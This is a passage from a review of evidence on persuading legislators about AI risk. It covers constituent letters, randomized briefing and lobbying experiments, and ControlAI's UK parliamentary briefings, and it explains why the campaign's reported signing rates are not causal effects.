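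A caller who names a specific bill also lets the legislator know what would satisfy them, such as a yes vote on the bullying bill. If the caller only asks the legislator to "take AI risk seriously," the legislator can reply with a sympathetic letter and do nothing more.

An upcoming vote isn't necessarily a close one. The New Mexico House passed a tax rebate from that special session by 51 to 16, according to Vote Smart (2008). A dozen members could have switched sides without changing the outcome, which may make it easier for members to follow their districts. Party leaders would pressure the same members much harder on a close vote.

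Bergan warns that his results may not carry over to prominent or polarising issues. Bullying got little coverage, and the parties had no settled positions on it, although some Republicans opposed the bill because they thought it would promote gay rights. AI regulation looked similar in 2021, but much less so since the president began pressing states not to regulate AI. A Republican legislator may therefore need more than 22 calls to be persuaded. Lobbying legislators directly can fail even on ordinary bills. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found no effect of lobbying in four field experiments.

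### How staff read constituent opinion

An aide usually stands between the constituent and the legislator. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) surveyed senior congressional staff, compared their estimates of constituents' opinions with constituents' actual opinions, and found that the estimates were systematically wrong. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information made less accurate estimates, and staff also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them.

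If the same holds for AI, an aide who hears mostly from technology companies may underestimate how many voters want regulation. The office could then learn something new from constituents' letters, even if their arguments are familiar.

The argument in a constituent's letter may not reach the legislator. The former New York congressman who wrote the article in The New Republic recalled that his briefing memos usually gave a tally of constituents' emails and calls on an upcoming vote. In such a tally, a letter about extinction and a letter about wrongful arrest each count as one "yes," and a letter that names no bill may not be counted. The frame then matters only if it changes how many people write or makes a letter striking enough for an aide to pass on.

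Evidence from social media is less encouraging for ethical arguments about AI. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Daniel Schiff (2024) analysed about five million public Twitter messages on AI, along with messages from members of Congress, from 2017 to 2021. He tested whether increases in public discussion of a theme tended to precede increases in members' discussion of it. Public attention to AI did precede attention in Congress, but this influence appeared only when the public talked about economics, not ethics.

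In the 2021 email experiment, by contrast, legislators' offices engaged about equally with economic and ethical messages. Both findings can be right, since clicking on an email about wrongful arrests is private, and members may prefer to talk about jobs and growth in public. But Schiff's study is observational. A new product or a factory closure could get the public talking about AI first and Congress a few days later, without either influencing the other. Most people who tweet about AI aren't writing to their own representative, so the study can't show how an office would treat a constituent's letter. It also didn't treat catastrophic risk as a separate theme.

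### A campaign about AI risk

*Writing Your Representatives* counts only two randomized trials of campaigns that send messages to legislators, the ones in New Hampshire and Michigan. It also lists several groups that help people write to their representatives about AI. One of them, ControlAI, campaigns against developing superhuman AI. Its website lets visitors send their representatives a form letter or their own message. The form letter discusses the risk of human extinction in general terms and doesn't mention any legislation.

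Finding that members who received many of these letters were much more likely to speak about AI risk would not show that the letters worked. Visitors to the site choose whether to write, and those who do probably cluster in districts with universities and technology firms, where the member would hear about AI anyway. A frightening news story could also prompt both the letters and the speech. The form letter includes no request for a particular vote, so there is no obvious roll call to check for an effect.

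ControlAI could use the Michigan method to test whether letters work. It would pick a bill, choose half the members of a legislature at random, and ask supporters to write only to those members until the vote. To compare frames, it could have some supporters write about extinction and others about present harms. But if a legislature of 148 members were split into three equal groups, comparing two of them would reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more, over twice the effect of the Michigan calls. Accounting for past votes and running the trial in several states with similar bills would make the estimate more precise, but testing whether letters work at all would still be much more feasible than testing which letters work best.

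A message that impresses legislators may still fail if it leads fewer constituents to write to them. In the experiment by Battiston and his colleagues, some messages about AI made people less willing to sign a petition.

The same forum post estimates how many messages such campaigns would need to change the outcome of one vote. The median estimate is 17,000 messages in Michigan, costing about $440,000 in volunteers' time, and 2.2 million in Congress, costing about $58 million. The post acknowledges that the evidence is weak, and its 90 percent range for Congress runs from 810,000 to 17 million messages.

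The model's largest assumption is that each message adds a fixed amount of influence. The Michigan data don't support this, since 65 calls did no better than 22. If the first few messages have most of the influence, a campaign should spread its letters over many offices, and the cost per vote could be far lower than the model suggests. The cost could also be far higher, if Congress ignores small numbers of letters. The model estimates the cost of changing a vote, so it doesn't apply to a letter that doesn't mention one.

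### The ethics of experimenting on officials

Daniel Linville, who chaired the technology committee in West Virginia's House of Delegates, received some of the Cornell emails. He complained to the columnist Erick Erickson that he and others had spent time on constituents who did not exist, and that he could not get the researchers to answer his questions. Erickson (2023) calls the legislators victims in *There Probably Needs to Be a Law*. He also writes that AI generated all the letters, but students wrote about half of them. Many state legislators have day jobs and share a few staff, so responding to invented constituents may leave less time for real ones.

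If reading each email took one minute and each reply took five, the experiment used about 1,000 hours of legislative time, or eight minutes per legislator. That is a small burden for learning whether offices can spot machine-written mail, but legislators didn't agree to it, and other researchers' audits add to it.

Defenders of audits have a good argument for deception in some cases. An office that knows it is being tested for racial bias will answer everyone promptly, so asking for consent would make the measurement useless. Because legislators hold public office, how they treat constituents is also a matter of public interest. The argument for deception is strongest for discrimination, which officials would deny if asked. It is weaker for ways of framing AI risk, because researchers can test those openly with a survey or with real advocates.

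Besides taking up time, these experiments may do longer-lasting harm to trust. A legislator who learns that a moving letter came from a university may be slower to believe the next one, even if it comes from a teenager who needs help. Kreps and Kriner warned about this loss of confidence in constituents' mail, and their own method adds to it slightly.

The Cornell project went through an additional ethics review because of the deception. Gothamist reported that the researchers contacted some legislators afterwards to explain, while The New Republic reported that they informed everyone. Telling everyone is the better practice, as long as someone answers the questions that follow. Researchers can also limit the burden by sending each office one short message instead of five, asking for something that takes a minute to answer, and avoiding the busiest weeks of the session.

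Using real constituents removes most of the deception. The Michigan callers lived in the district and had agreed to support the bill. An ethics board also approved that study. But the study may have changed the law, a problem that fake letters on general topics mostly avoid. If three quarters of the legislators were assigned calls, an effect of 12 percentage points amounts to about 13 votes. The usual defence is that the coalition would have campaigned anyway and the researchers only decided whom it called. That defence fails if the researchers pay for calls that nobody would otherwise have made, so anyone planning a similar trial on an AI bill should settle beforehand who is paying and whose campaign it is.

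## Briefings given to randomly chosen legislators

The briefing and lobbying experiments below dealt with veterans' benefits, college funding and local taxes, so they apply to AI only by analogy. A search up to December 2026 found no published experiment that randomly assigned legislators to receive a briefing on AI. Advocates have briefed many legislators on AI, but without a comparison group.

### How a randomized briefing works

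The researcher lists the eligible legislators, usually leaving out party leaders and anyone closely involved in the study. The researcher then randomly chooses whom to offer a briefing, and sometimes which bill it covers. Weeks later, the researcher checks a public record, such as the list of each bill's cosponsors, and compares all the legislators who were offered a briefing, including those who declined, with those who weren't.

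Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he got access to a Southern state's legislature as a PhD student by asking the speaker's chief of staff for permission and then working as an unpaid intern for the veterans caucus, an informal group of legislators interested in veterans' issues. His first experiment, in 2015, covered 76 of the 99 members of the lower house and 16 bills, nearly all the veterans bills of that session. He briefed each legislator on four of the bills.

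Each meeting lasted about 15 minutes. For each bill, Zelizer gave the legislator a short report on the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. One bill dealt with a state scholarship that ended after a set number of course credits. Students training to be military officers had to take extra courses, so they could lose up to two semesters of funding. The bill would have exempted those courses from the limit, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer said nothing about what party leaders or interest groups wanted, and told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

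All 76 legislators agreed to meet him. He briefed 74 in person and one by phone, and an assistant stood in for the remaining legislator. He did not tell them that he would later check which bills they had cosponsored, so they had little reason to act differently for the sake of the study.

### What the briefings changed

Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.1 to 9.6). The published version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), reports this as a 60 percent increase. A bill gained about one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on it. Each meeting covered four bills, so this works out to about one extra signature for every five meetings.

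Zelizer could detect such a small effect because he randomized which bills each legislator was briefed on. If he had instead briefed 38 legislators on a single bill and left the other 38 unbriefed, a few members who cosponsor almost everything could have landed in the briefed group by chance, and the minimum detectable effect would have been about 17 points. In his design, each legislator had four briefed bills and 12 unbriefed ones, so a member's habit of cosponsoring almost everything affects both and largely cancels out. Differences in bills' popularity cancel out in the same way, because some legislators were briefed on a given bill and others weren't. When Zelizer adjusted for each legislator's and each bill's usual rate of cosponsorship, the estimate was 5.0 points and the standard error fell from 2.2 to 1.7, a gain in precision equivalent to having about two thirds more data.

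Zelizer also checked whether a briefing on one bill affected support for another, and found no clear sign that it did.

One bill had a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected only after the briefings. Legislators who had heard about the error were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill (standard error 12) and 17 points less likely to vote for it (standard error 9). Among the others, 93 percent voted yes. This is weak evidence, since the estimates are imprecise and come from 76 legislators and one bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards. But it suggests that legislators listened to the content of the briefings and didn't just cosponsor any bill the intern mentioned.

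Including the flawed bill also makes the main effect look smaller. That bill seems to account for 56 of the study's 115 cosponsorships. By the published figures, legislators cosponsored about 4 percent of the other 15 bills without a briefing and 10 percent with one.

The briefings mostly influenced legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured that inclination by how often a legislator had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Briefings raised cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 percent among legislators who had done so at an average rate, but made little difference among those who had done so at a low rate. The pattern was statistically significant when he used cosponsorship from the same session, but not when he used the previous session, which excluded new members. If the pattern holds for AI, a briefing on a safety bill would win support from the sponsor's usual allies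 but change few opponents' positions.

### Four experiments with lobbyists

Camp and colleagues tested whether lobbyists could get similar results. They ran the first of their four experiments in Zelizer's legislature a year later, and the other three in a Northeastern state whose legislators are well paid and meet all year.

| Experiment | Lobbyist and method | Legislators | Outcome | Result of lobbying |
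|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, South, 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 81 | Cosponsoring veterans bills | 1–3 points less support |
| 2, Northeast, 2016 | A college's own lobbyist, two emails per issue | 210 | Tweeting support for student aid or building grants | 1–3 points less support |
| 3, Northeast, 2017 | The same lobbyist, email and post | 206 | The same | 1–3 points less support |
| 4, Northeast, 2018 | President of a colleges' association, email | 196 | Tweeting support for student aid | No tweets in either group |

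None of the differences was statistically significant. Sending the research again didn't help either. In the second and third experiments combined, legislators tweeted support 2.4 percent of the time if the lobbyist had never sent them the research, 3.2 percent if he had sent it once, and 1.2 percent if he had sent it in both years.

These experiments rule out large effects better than small ones. In the second experiment, each legislator got a research sheet on one of two budget items, which gives 210 cases with the sheet and 210 without. Because the baseline tweet rate was low, the minimum detectable effect is about 4 percentage points, which would nearly triple that rate. The lobbyist asked everyone to tweet, whether or not they got a sheet. The second and third experiments therefore tested whether research adds anything to a lobbyist's request, and only the fourth compared legislators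 who got an email with legislators who were not contacted.

The first experiment is the closest to Zelizer's, and its result is also imprecise. In *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”*, Zelizer (2018) estimates the advocate's effect at 0.7 points (standard error 3.6) among legislators who shared offices, after adjusting for differences between bills and legislators. The true effect could be from about −6 to +8 points, a range that includes the 5 points from the year before.

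### Why lobbyists seem to do worse

Camp and colleagues think the messenger matters most. In the first experiment, a caucus staffer gave other randomly chosen legislators the same kind of briefing as the advocate and raised cosponsorship by about 4 points. The advocate was a disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators and met 22 of the 24 assigned to him. His briefings did not have the same success, perhaps because legislators trust their own institution's staff more than someone who wants a bill to pass.

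That explanation is plausible, but the experiment hardly tests it. Among legislators who shared offices, the staffer's effect was 4.4 points with a standard error of 3.7, so it isn't clearly different from zero or from the advocate's 0.7. A different person played each role, and one may have been better at explaining bills. A study would need at least six times as much data to reliably detect a 4-point gap between two messengers.

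The setting of a meeting may matter as much as who delivers the message. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment in which lobbying a legislator's staff raised the legislator's public support for an education item by 12 points. The lobbying worked only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, not when they met in the capitol.

The type of bill probably explains some of the difference between the Southern and Northeastern results. Veterans bills were popular with both parties, and legislators could support them by cosponsoring. Student aid was an item in the state budget, which nobody can cosponsor. A legislator might have backed it in private negotiations and seen no point in tweeting about it. One legislator replied to the lobbyist that he was "on board" and was already talking to the chair of the higher education committee.

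The experiments also differed in timing. Zelizer gave his briefings in weeks five to eight of a session of about 14 weeks, when most legislators had not yet signed anything. The college lobbyists wrote when the content of the budget items was largely settled and the items were heading to the floor. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is still drafting the bill or deciding whether to give it a hearing.

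Legislators in the Southern state also had more to learn. None of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs. Afterward, the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 to 4.7 percent, which may mean members had lost their main source of information. In the Northeast, dozens of colleges were lobbying for student aid around the time of the fourth experiment, so legislators had little to learn from another email.

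The messenger, the bill, the timing and the legislators' prior knowledge all differed between the two states, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed. On most of these counts, an advocate who briefs legislators about catastrophic AI risk today is more like the college lobbyists than Zelizer. She wants something, the subject is contentious, and companies and other groups have already spoken to the same offices. Legislators might be more receptive to the same material if it came from the legislature's own research staff. Zelizer expects colleagues to influence each other less on contested or prominent issues, where legislators are better informed.

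### When a briefed legislator influences a colleague

Legislators often copy colleagues they trust, a habit that political scientists call cue-taking. In a briefing experiment it causes spillover.

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 legislators share 50 offices. A researcher briefs one legislator in each office on a bill that 10 percent of legislators would cosponsor without a briefing.

| | 50 briefed legislators | Their 50 officemates |
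|---|---|---|
| Would have cosponsored anyway | 5 | 5 |
| Persuaded by the briefing | 10 | 0 |
| Persuaded by the officemate | 0 | 5 |
| Total cosponsors | 15 (30%) | 10 (20%) |

The briefings produced 15 extra cosponsors, but the simple comparison shows an effect of only 10 percentage points, or five extra cosponsors among the 50 briefed legislators. It does not count the five officemates who signed because of the briefings, and it also subtracts them from the effect as if they would have signed anyway.

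The solution is to brief no one in some offices. In those offices 10 percent would cosponsor, so the researcher could see that the briefing raised support by 20 points among those who heard it and by 10 points among their officemates.

Zelizer's legislature suited this method because most members shared a suite with one or two others, often friends from the same party. Their assistants sat together in a common room, where Zelizer also had a small desk. In the second year he made sure that the staffer never briefed two members of the same office on the same bill, which gave him more cases where only the officemate had heard about it. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, his 2019 article, combines the two years. The dissertation gives these effects, compared with cases where neither officemate had a briefing:

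| Who heard about the bill | Rise in cosponsorship | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The legislator only | 4.5 points | 1.9 |
| The officemate only | 3.5 points | 1.6 |
| Both | 11.8 points | 2.9 |

The effect on officemates is 79 percent as large as the effect on the briefed legislators. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer 2019) describes this as eight officemates won over for every ten legislators persuaded by a briefing. In the later Niskanen Center interview, Zelizer put the figure at about 60 percent. Both figures are very imprecise, because the officemate effect alone could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 6.6 points. That effect also comes entirely from the second year, when the estimate was 6.4 points, compared with zero in the first. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference between the years, but advocates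 can't count on gaining eight more supporters for every ten legislators they persuade.

The timing of the signatures makes cue-taking more believable. Support began to rise around week 8 or 9 among briefed legislators, but only from week 10 or 12 among their officemates, as if the officemates had waited to see what their colleagues did. The officemate effect was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and close to zero for bills that died in committee, perhaps because legislators ask a colleague's opinion only once they have to vote.

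The combined effect of 11.8 points is larger than the other two effects added together, so hearing about a bill from both a staffer and a colleague may be especially persuasive. But that figure is based on only 88 cases.

Spillover probably distorted Zelizer's original estimate only slightly. He briefed each legislator on only a quarter of the bills, so an officemate effect of 3.5 points would have raised support in the comparison group by less than 1 point. Spillover would distort the estimate more in a study that briefs half of a chamber on one AI bill, especially if members discuss the bill in party meetings.

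Researchers who expect a lot of spillover can assign whole offices, committees or even legislatures and brief everyone in the chosen groups, so that persuasion within a group counts towards the effect. This makes the estimate less precise, as Purtle and his colleagues found when they assigned whole states. If officemates always took the same position, 100 legislators in 50 offices would provide only 50 independent observations.

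In another design, Zelizer picked bills at random for a bipartisan caucus of first-term members to discuss. Discussion increased cosponsorship and votes for the chosen bills, and cosponsorship rose most among legislators from the party opposite the sponsor's. This is more encouraging for a divisive subject than the one-to-one briefings, which mainly influenced the sponsor's allies. But the effect on votes is hard to interpret because almost every bill that reached a vote was popular anyway.

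### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) found that a single briefing could change what a government does. They worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, which holds a convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter described trials in which such letters had raised tax payments, then gave each mayor a short written summary.

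About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. In the comparison group, 32 percent did. Attending the session raised the share by 10.3 points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the data are barely compatible with no effect. Averaged over all the invited municipalities, including the majority whose mayors didn't attend, the rise is about 4 points, or roughly 34 municipalities.

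Other results make it more likely that the effect was real. Hjort and colleagues found a similar increase whether they asked mayors or finance staff, who had less reason to please the researchers. Attendance also made respondents' estimates of the letters' effect more accurate, including those of finance staff who had not been at the convention. Attendance had no effect on electronic purchasing, an unrelated policy that the interviewers asked about as a check.

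The letters were cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and the invitation came from an organization the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues also can't tell whether the evidence persuaded the mayors or a plain recommendation would have worked as well. In a separate experiment with 764 local officials, mostly mayors, they did find that research changed beliefs. Officials who learned the results of a study on early childhood programmes adjusted their own estimates towards those results, and adjusted them more when the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

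Mayors can also act on what they learn more directly than legislators can. A Brazilian mayor who likes the idea of reminder letters can tell the tax office to send them. A state legislator can add her name to a bill, but a committee still has to approve it, both chambers have to pass it and the governor usually has to sign it. The scholarship bill for trainee officers had an appealing cause and a modest cost but still failed. A briefing that persuades 5 percent of a 99-member chamber adds about five supporters, which may not bring the bill any closer to becoming law.

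A mayor who hears about a wrongful arrest may be able to stop the city's police from using facial recognition, so a briefing on present harms could change policy quickly. No mayor has similar control over how companies train advanced AI, so a briefing on catastrophic risk would need to reach people who do, or persuade enough legislators to pass a law.

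## AI risk briefings without a comparison group

Some advocates have described how legislators and their staff react when told in person that AI could cause human extinction. The most detailed accounts come from ControlAI, which campaigns against superhuman AI, and from Akash Wasil, who met congressional staff in 2023. Neither chose at random whom to brief, so their accounts can't establish whether the briefings caused what happened afterward.

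### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 as a policy adviser at ControlAI. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), a similar share were in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

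She advises against opening with the claim that AI could wipe out humanity, because the listener will ask how, and an adviser from a campaign group has little authority to answer. Instead, she starts with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and shows the parliamentarian the Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who signed it. Some parliamentarians are surprised to see people who are building the technology on the list, which gives her a chance to explain why those people are concerned. Developers train AI systems on data instead of programming each behaviour, so they don't really understand how the systems work.

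She then asks why governments should treat AI differently from other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a medicine. She also brings newspaper articles and a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 87 percent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Finally, she asks the parliamentarian to publicly support ControlAI's campaign statement. By her count, one in three of the lawmakers she met did so.

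Some parliamentarians told her they suspected that technology executives talk up the danger to attract investment. One trusted company boards to stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk. A staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. Others asked how a government that couldn't get videos of suicides off the internet could manage something as powerful as AI. More evidence of danger might persuade the staffer, but it could make those who doubted the government's ability feel even more helpless.

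### What the supporters signed

García Martínez gives the full text of the statement in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The statement is milder than a warning that AI may kill everyone. It first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for helping growth and public services, but says that superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people) would compromise national and global security. It ends by calling on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

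A supporter of the statement can therefore say that she only repeated what experts had said and asked the government to keep its word, which is much easier to defend than predicting extinction in her own name. The statement also combines catastrophic risk with national security and economic growth, so even a randomized test of it wouldn't isolate the effect of the extinction warning.

Signing is also riskier for some politicians than for others. Members of the House of Lords have no voters to answer to, so they risk less by signing a statement that sounds eccentric. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, which makes about 46 of the 650 MPs. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

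### How support grew

ControlAI and its allies have published several counts since the first account. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) reports that about one in two briefed UK lawmakers go on to support the campaign.

| Account | Latest date covered | Briefings | UK supporters | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| García Martínez, first account | May 2025 | 70+ UK parliamentarians | Not given | 1 in 3 |
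| García Martínez, second account | February 2026 | 126 with UK parliamentarians | 100+ | Not given |
| Andrea | March 2026 | 279 lawmakers in all countries | 110+ | About 1 in 2 |
| lgonza | May 2026 | 160+ UK meetings | 125 | 48.5% |

The rise from a third to a half understates the increase, because the later figure includes the early briefings. If each of the 160 meetings was a first briefing of one parliamentarian, and the rate among the first 70 stayed at one in three, then the rate among the other 90 was about 60 percent.

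A better pitch could explain this, since García Martínez revised hers constantly. But she also says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Growth was steady up to 40 or 50 supporters, then sped up as supporters introduced colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs through ControlAI's website, and members saw people they trusted taking part. She adds that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development made parliamentarians more receptive. If she is right, the same 45 minutes of argument would have won more signatures in 2026 than in 2024 without being any more persuasive.

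The 48.5 percent also excludes people who signed by email, or in person before their meeting started. Under the same assumption about the 160 meetings, briefings produced about 78 signatures, so about 47 of the 125 supporters signed without being briefed first. Some of them had probably heard the arguments from colleagues, and lgonza attributes 5 to 10 signatures to constituents' emails alone.

In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter, published by ControlAI, asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill banning the development of superintelligent AI in the UK, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government said it did not support the bill. Signing such a letter does not show that someone will later vote accordingly.

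### Meetings with congressional staff in 2023

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings Wasil held in May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Wasil worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but the trip was his own idea. He sent a mass email to staff who handled technology policy, and many replied. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director.

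His pitch was less direct than ControlAI's. He talked about global security risks and his ideas for regulating advanced AI, and mentioned the extinction statement once it was public. He presented loss of control as one of several threats, and later thought he should have emphasized it more.

Few staff dismissed extinction as science fiction, though Wasil had expected them to. Many could see how AI might threaten global security, and some were already worried. Their doubts were mainly about what to do. They asked how Congress could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China, and many wanted to see a draft bill, which he did not have. Staff often seemed concerned about extinction but didn't plan to work on it or expect their member to.

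About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Wasil counted only about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. That is around 7 percent of his meetings. ControlAI's rate was far higher, at one in three, but García Martínez was counting signatures from members, not committed allies among staff. If Wasil had brought a statement and met members who were free to sign it, his trip might have looked much more successful without changing any more minds.

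Both advocates warn that polite feedback means little, because people in these offices rarely tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. They looked instead for actions that took some effort, such as an introduction to a colleague.

Concern about AI can also fade, or at least not lead to legislation. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. According to lgonza, he was also the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that a year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down. He wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent, much as the staffers Wasil met had wanted a draft bill.

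### Why "one in three" is not a causal effect

Attendance was voluntary. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, and later relied on cold emails. An MP who gives a stranger 45 minutes to talk about AI risk is probably more open to the message than one who ignores five emails. Later introductions probably favoured sympathetic colleagues too, since supporters know who is likely to be interested. Her account also omits how many people she contacted. If it took 700 invitations to get 70 meetings, one in three of those who came would be about one in 30 of those invited.

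ControlAI had no unbriefed comparison group either. Comparing briefed legislators with those it never contacted would make the briefings look more effective than they are, because hardly anyone signs a statement they haven't seen. A fairer comparison group would get a short email with the statement and a request to sign, but no briefing. Some supporters signed by email, which suggests that the request alone is sometimes enough.

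Without a comparison group, the briefings also get credit for changes caused by other events. In September 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that Congress was reacting to warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity. The same week, dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting new proposals to regulate AI models, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times, 2026). An advocate who had briefed 30 members of Congress a few days earlier would have seen many of them take up the subject, and might easily have concluded that the briefings had worked.

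The results also don't show which part of the pitch worked. Each parliamentarian heard about famous signatories, bridges, medicines, public opinion and poorly understood machines from someone who was trying hard to be likeable. The poll may have mattered more than the extinction warning. A briefing about present harms that used the same techniques might have won as many signatures or more.

Finally, the figures come from the campaign itself. Anyone can check the list of supporters, but only ControlAI knows how many people it met and whom it counted as briefed. Andrea's report ends with an appeal to donors. lgonza's assessment recommends more funding and comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest it discloses. Nothing suggests that either source invented its numbers, but a campaign can choose among several honest ways of counting and has little reason to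 choose the least flattering one.

### What random invitations would show

In an invented example, a legislature has 600 members. A campaign picks 300 at random and invites them to a briefing. Forty attend, and 13 of them sign a statement. None of the other 260 invited members signs. Three of the 300 members who were not invited also sign.

The raw rate among attenders is 13 out of 40, or 32.5 percent, which the campaign could truthfully report as "one in three". The intention-to-treat effect is much smaller:

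13/300 − 3/300 = 4.3% − 1.0% = 3.3 percentage points

Only 13.3 percent of the invited members attended, so the effect on attenders is 3.3 divided by 0.133, or 25 points.

The 25-point effect is smaller than the 32.5 percent signing rate among attenders because some attenders would have signed without a briefing. Because the campaign chose whom to invite at random, about 40 of the uninvited members would also have come if invited. None of the invited members who stayed away signed, so the three uninvited members who signed were presumably among those 40. If so, 7.5 percent of would-be attenders sign without a briefing and 32.5 percent sign with one.

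The raw rate stays the same however many uninvited members sign:

| Uninvited members who sign | Raw rate among attenders | Intention-to-treat effect | Effect on attenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | 4.3 points | 32.5 points |
| 3 | 32.5% | 3.3 points | 25 points |
| 10 | 32.5% | 1.0 point | 7.5 points |
| 13 | 32.5% | 0 | 0 |

ControlAI has published only the second column, so its one in three is compatible with every row.

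The calculation of the 25 points depends on four assumptions:

- The campaign really did choose at random, and did not quietly add a few friendly members to the invitation list.
- No uninvited member attended.
- The invitation affected signing only by getting people to attend. If an invited member reads the email, skips the briefing and signs, the division wrongly credits her signature to the briefing.
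- There was no spillover from attenders to uninvited colleagues. Otherwise the true effect would be larger than 25 points.

The last two assumptions would be doubtful in the real campaign, because some parliamentarians signed by email and García Martínez tried to end each meeting by asking which colleagues might be interested. The intention-to-treat effect would be safer to report because it doesn't need the third assumption.

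Even with 600 members, the estimated effect on attenders would be imprecise because it depends on 16 signatures. The 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to 44 points.

Such a trial would take ControlAI little extra effort. Its roughly three advisers working on the British parliament cannot meet every member at once, so ControlAI already has to decide whom to invite first. It could set the order at random, and the members still waiting would serve as the comparison group for a few months.

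### What the signatures do establish

More than 100 legislators have signed ControlAI's statement, which includes the word "extinction". Before the campaign began, ControlAI showed the statement to several MPs and staffers, and García Martínez recalls them all saying that nobody would sign anything with that word in it. The signatures show that this prediction was wrong, even without a comparison group.

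This matters for advocates who avoid the catastrophic-risk frame because they expect legislators to laugh at it. At least in Britain, a politician from any major party can sign a statement that mentions "extinction" and be in respectable company. The signatures show that the frame isn't disqualifying, but not whether it works better than another one.

The supporters also acted in public, which is better evidence of commitment than a click or a private survey answer. The early signatures are hard to explain without the briefings, because in early 2025 few parliamentarians had heard of superintelligence, hardly any colleagues had signed, and no other group seems to have been asking them to. The meetings probably caused a good share of the first few dozen signatures, though being asked to sign may have mattered as much as the argument. It is much less certain that the meetings caused a good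 share of the later ones.

lgonza tries to put the total in perspective by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 in 16 months works out at about 94 a year, on a much less familiar subject. But the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year, nearly twice as many as ControlAI has won in the House of Commons. These comparisons suggest that ControlAI recruits quickly. They can't show how many of its supporters would have signed without a briefing, because none of the other campaigns tells us anything about unbriefed legislators and AI.

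### A survey before and after a talk

Even without a comparison group, a study can improve on ControlAI's evidence by asking people what they think before they hear the message. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. The audience was people who chose to attend an evening book event, rather than legislators, and about half of them worked outside universities.

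Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching anonymous surveys before and after the event.

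| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The second row shows most clearly why the first survey was useful. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience already agreed with the speaker, and afterwards 96 percent did. If the organisers had surveyed people only at the end, they could have reported only the 96 percent, and readers might have credited that agreement to the talk.

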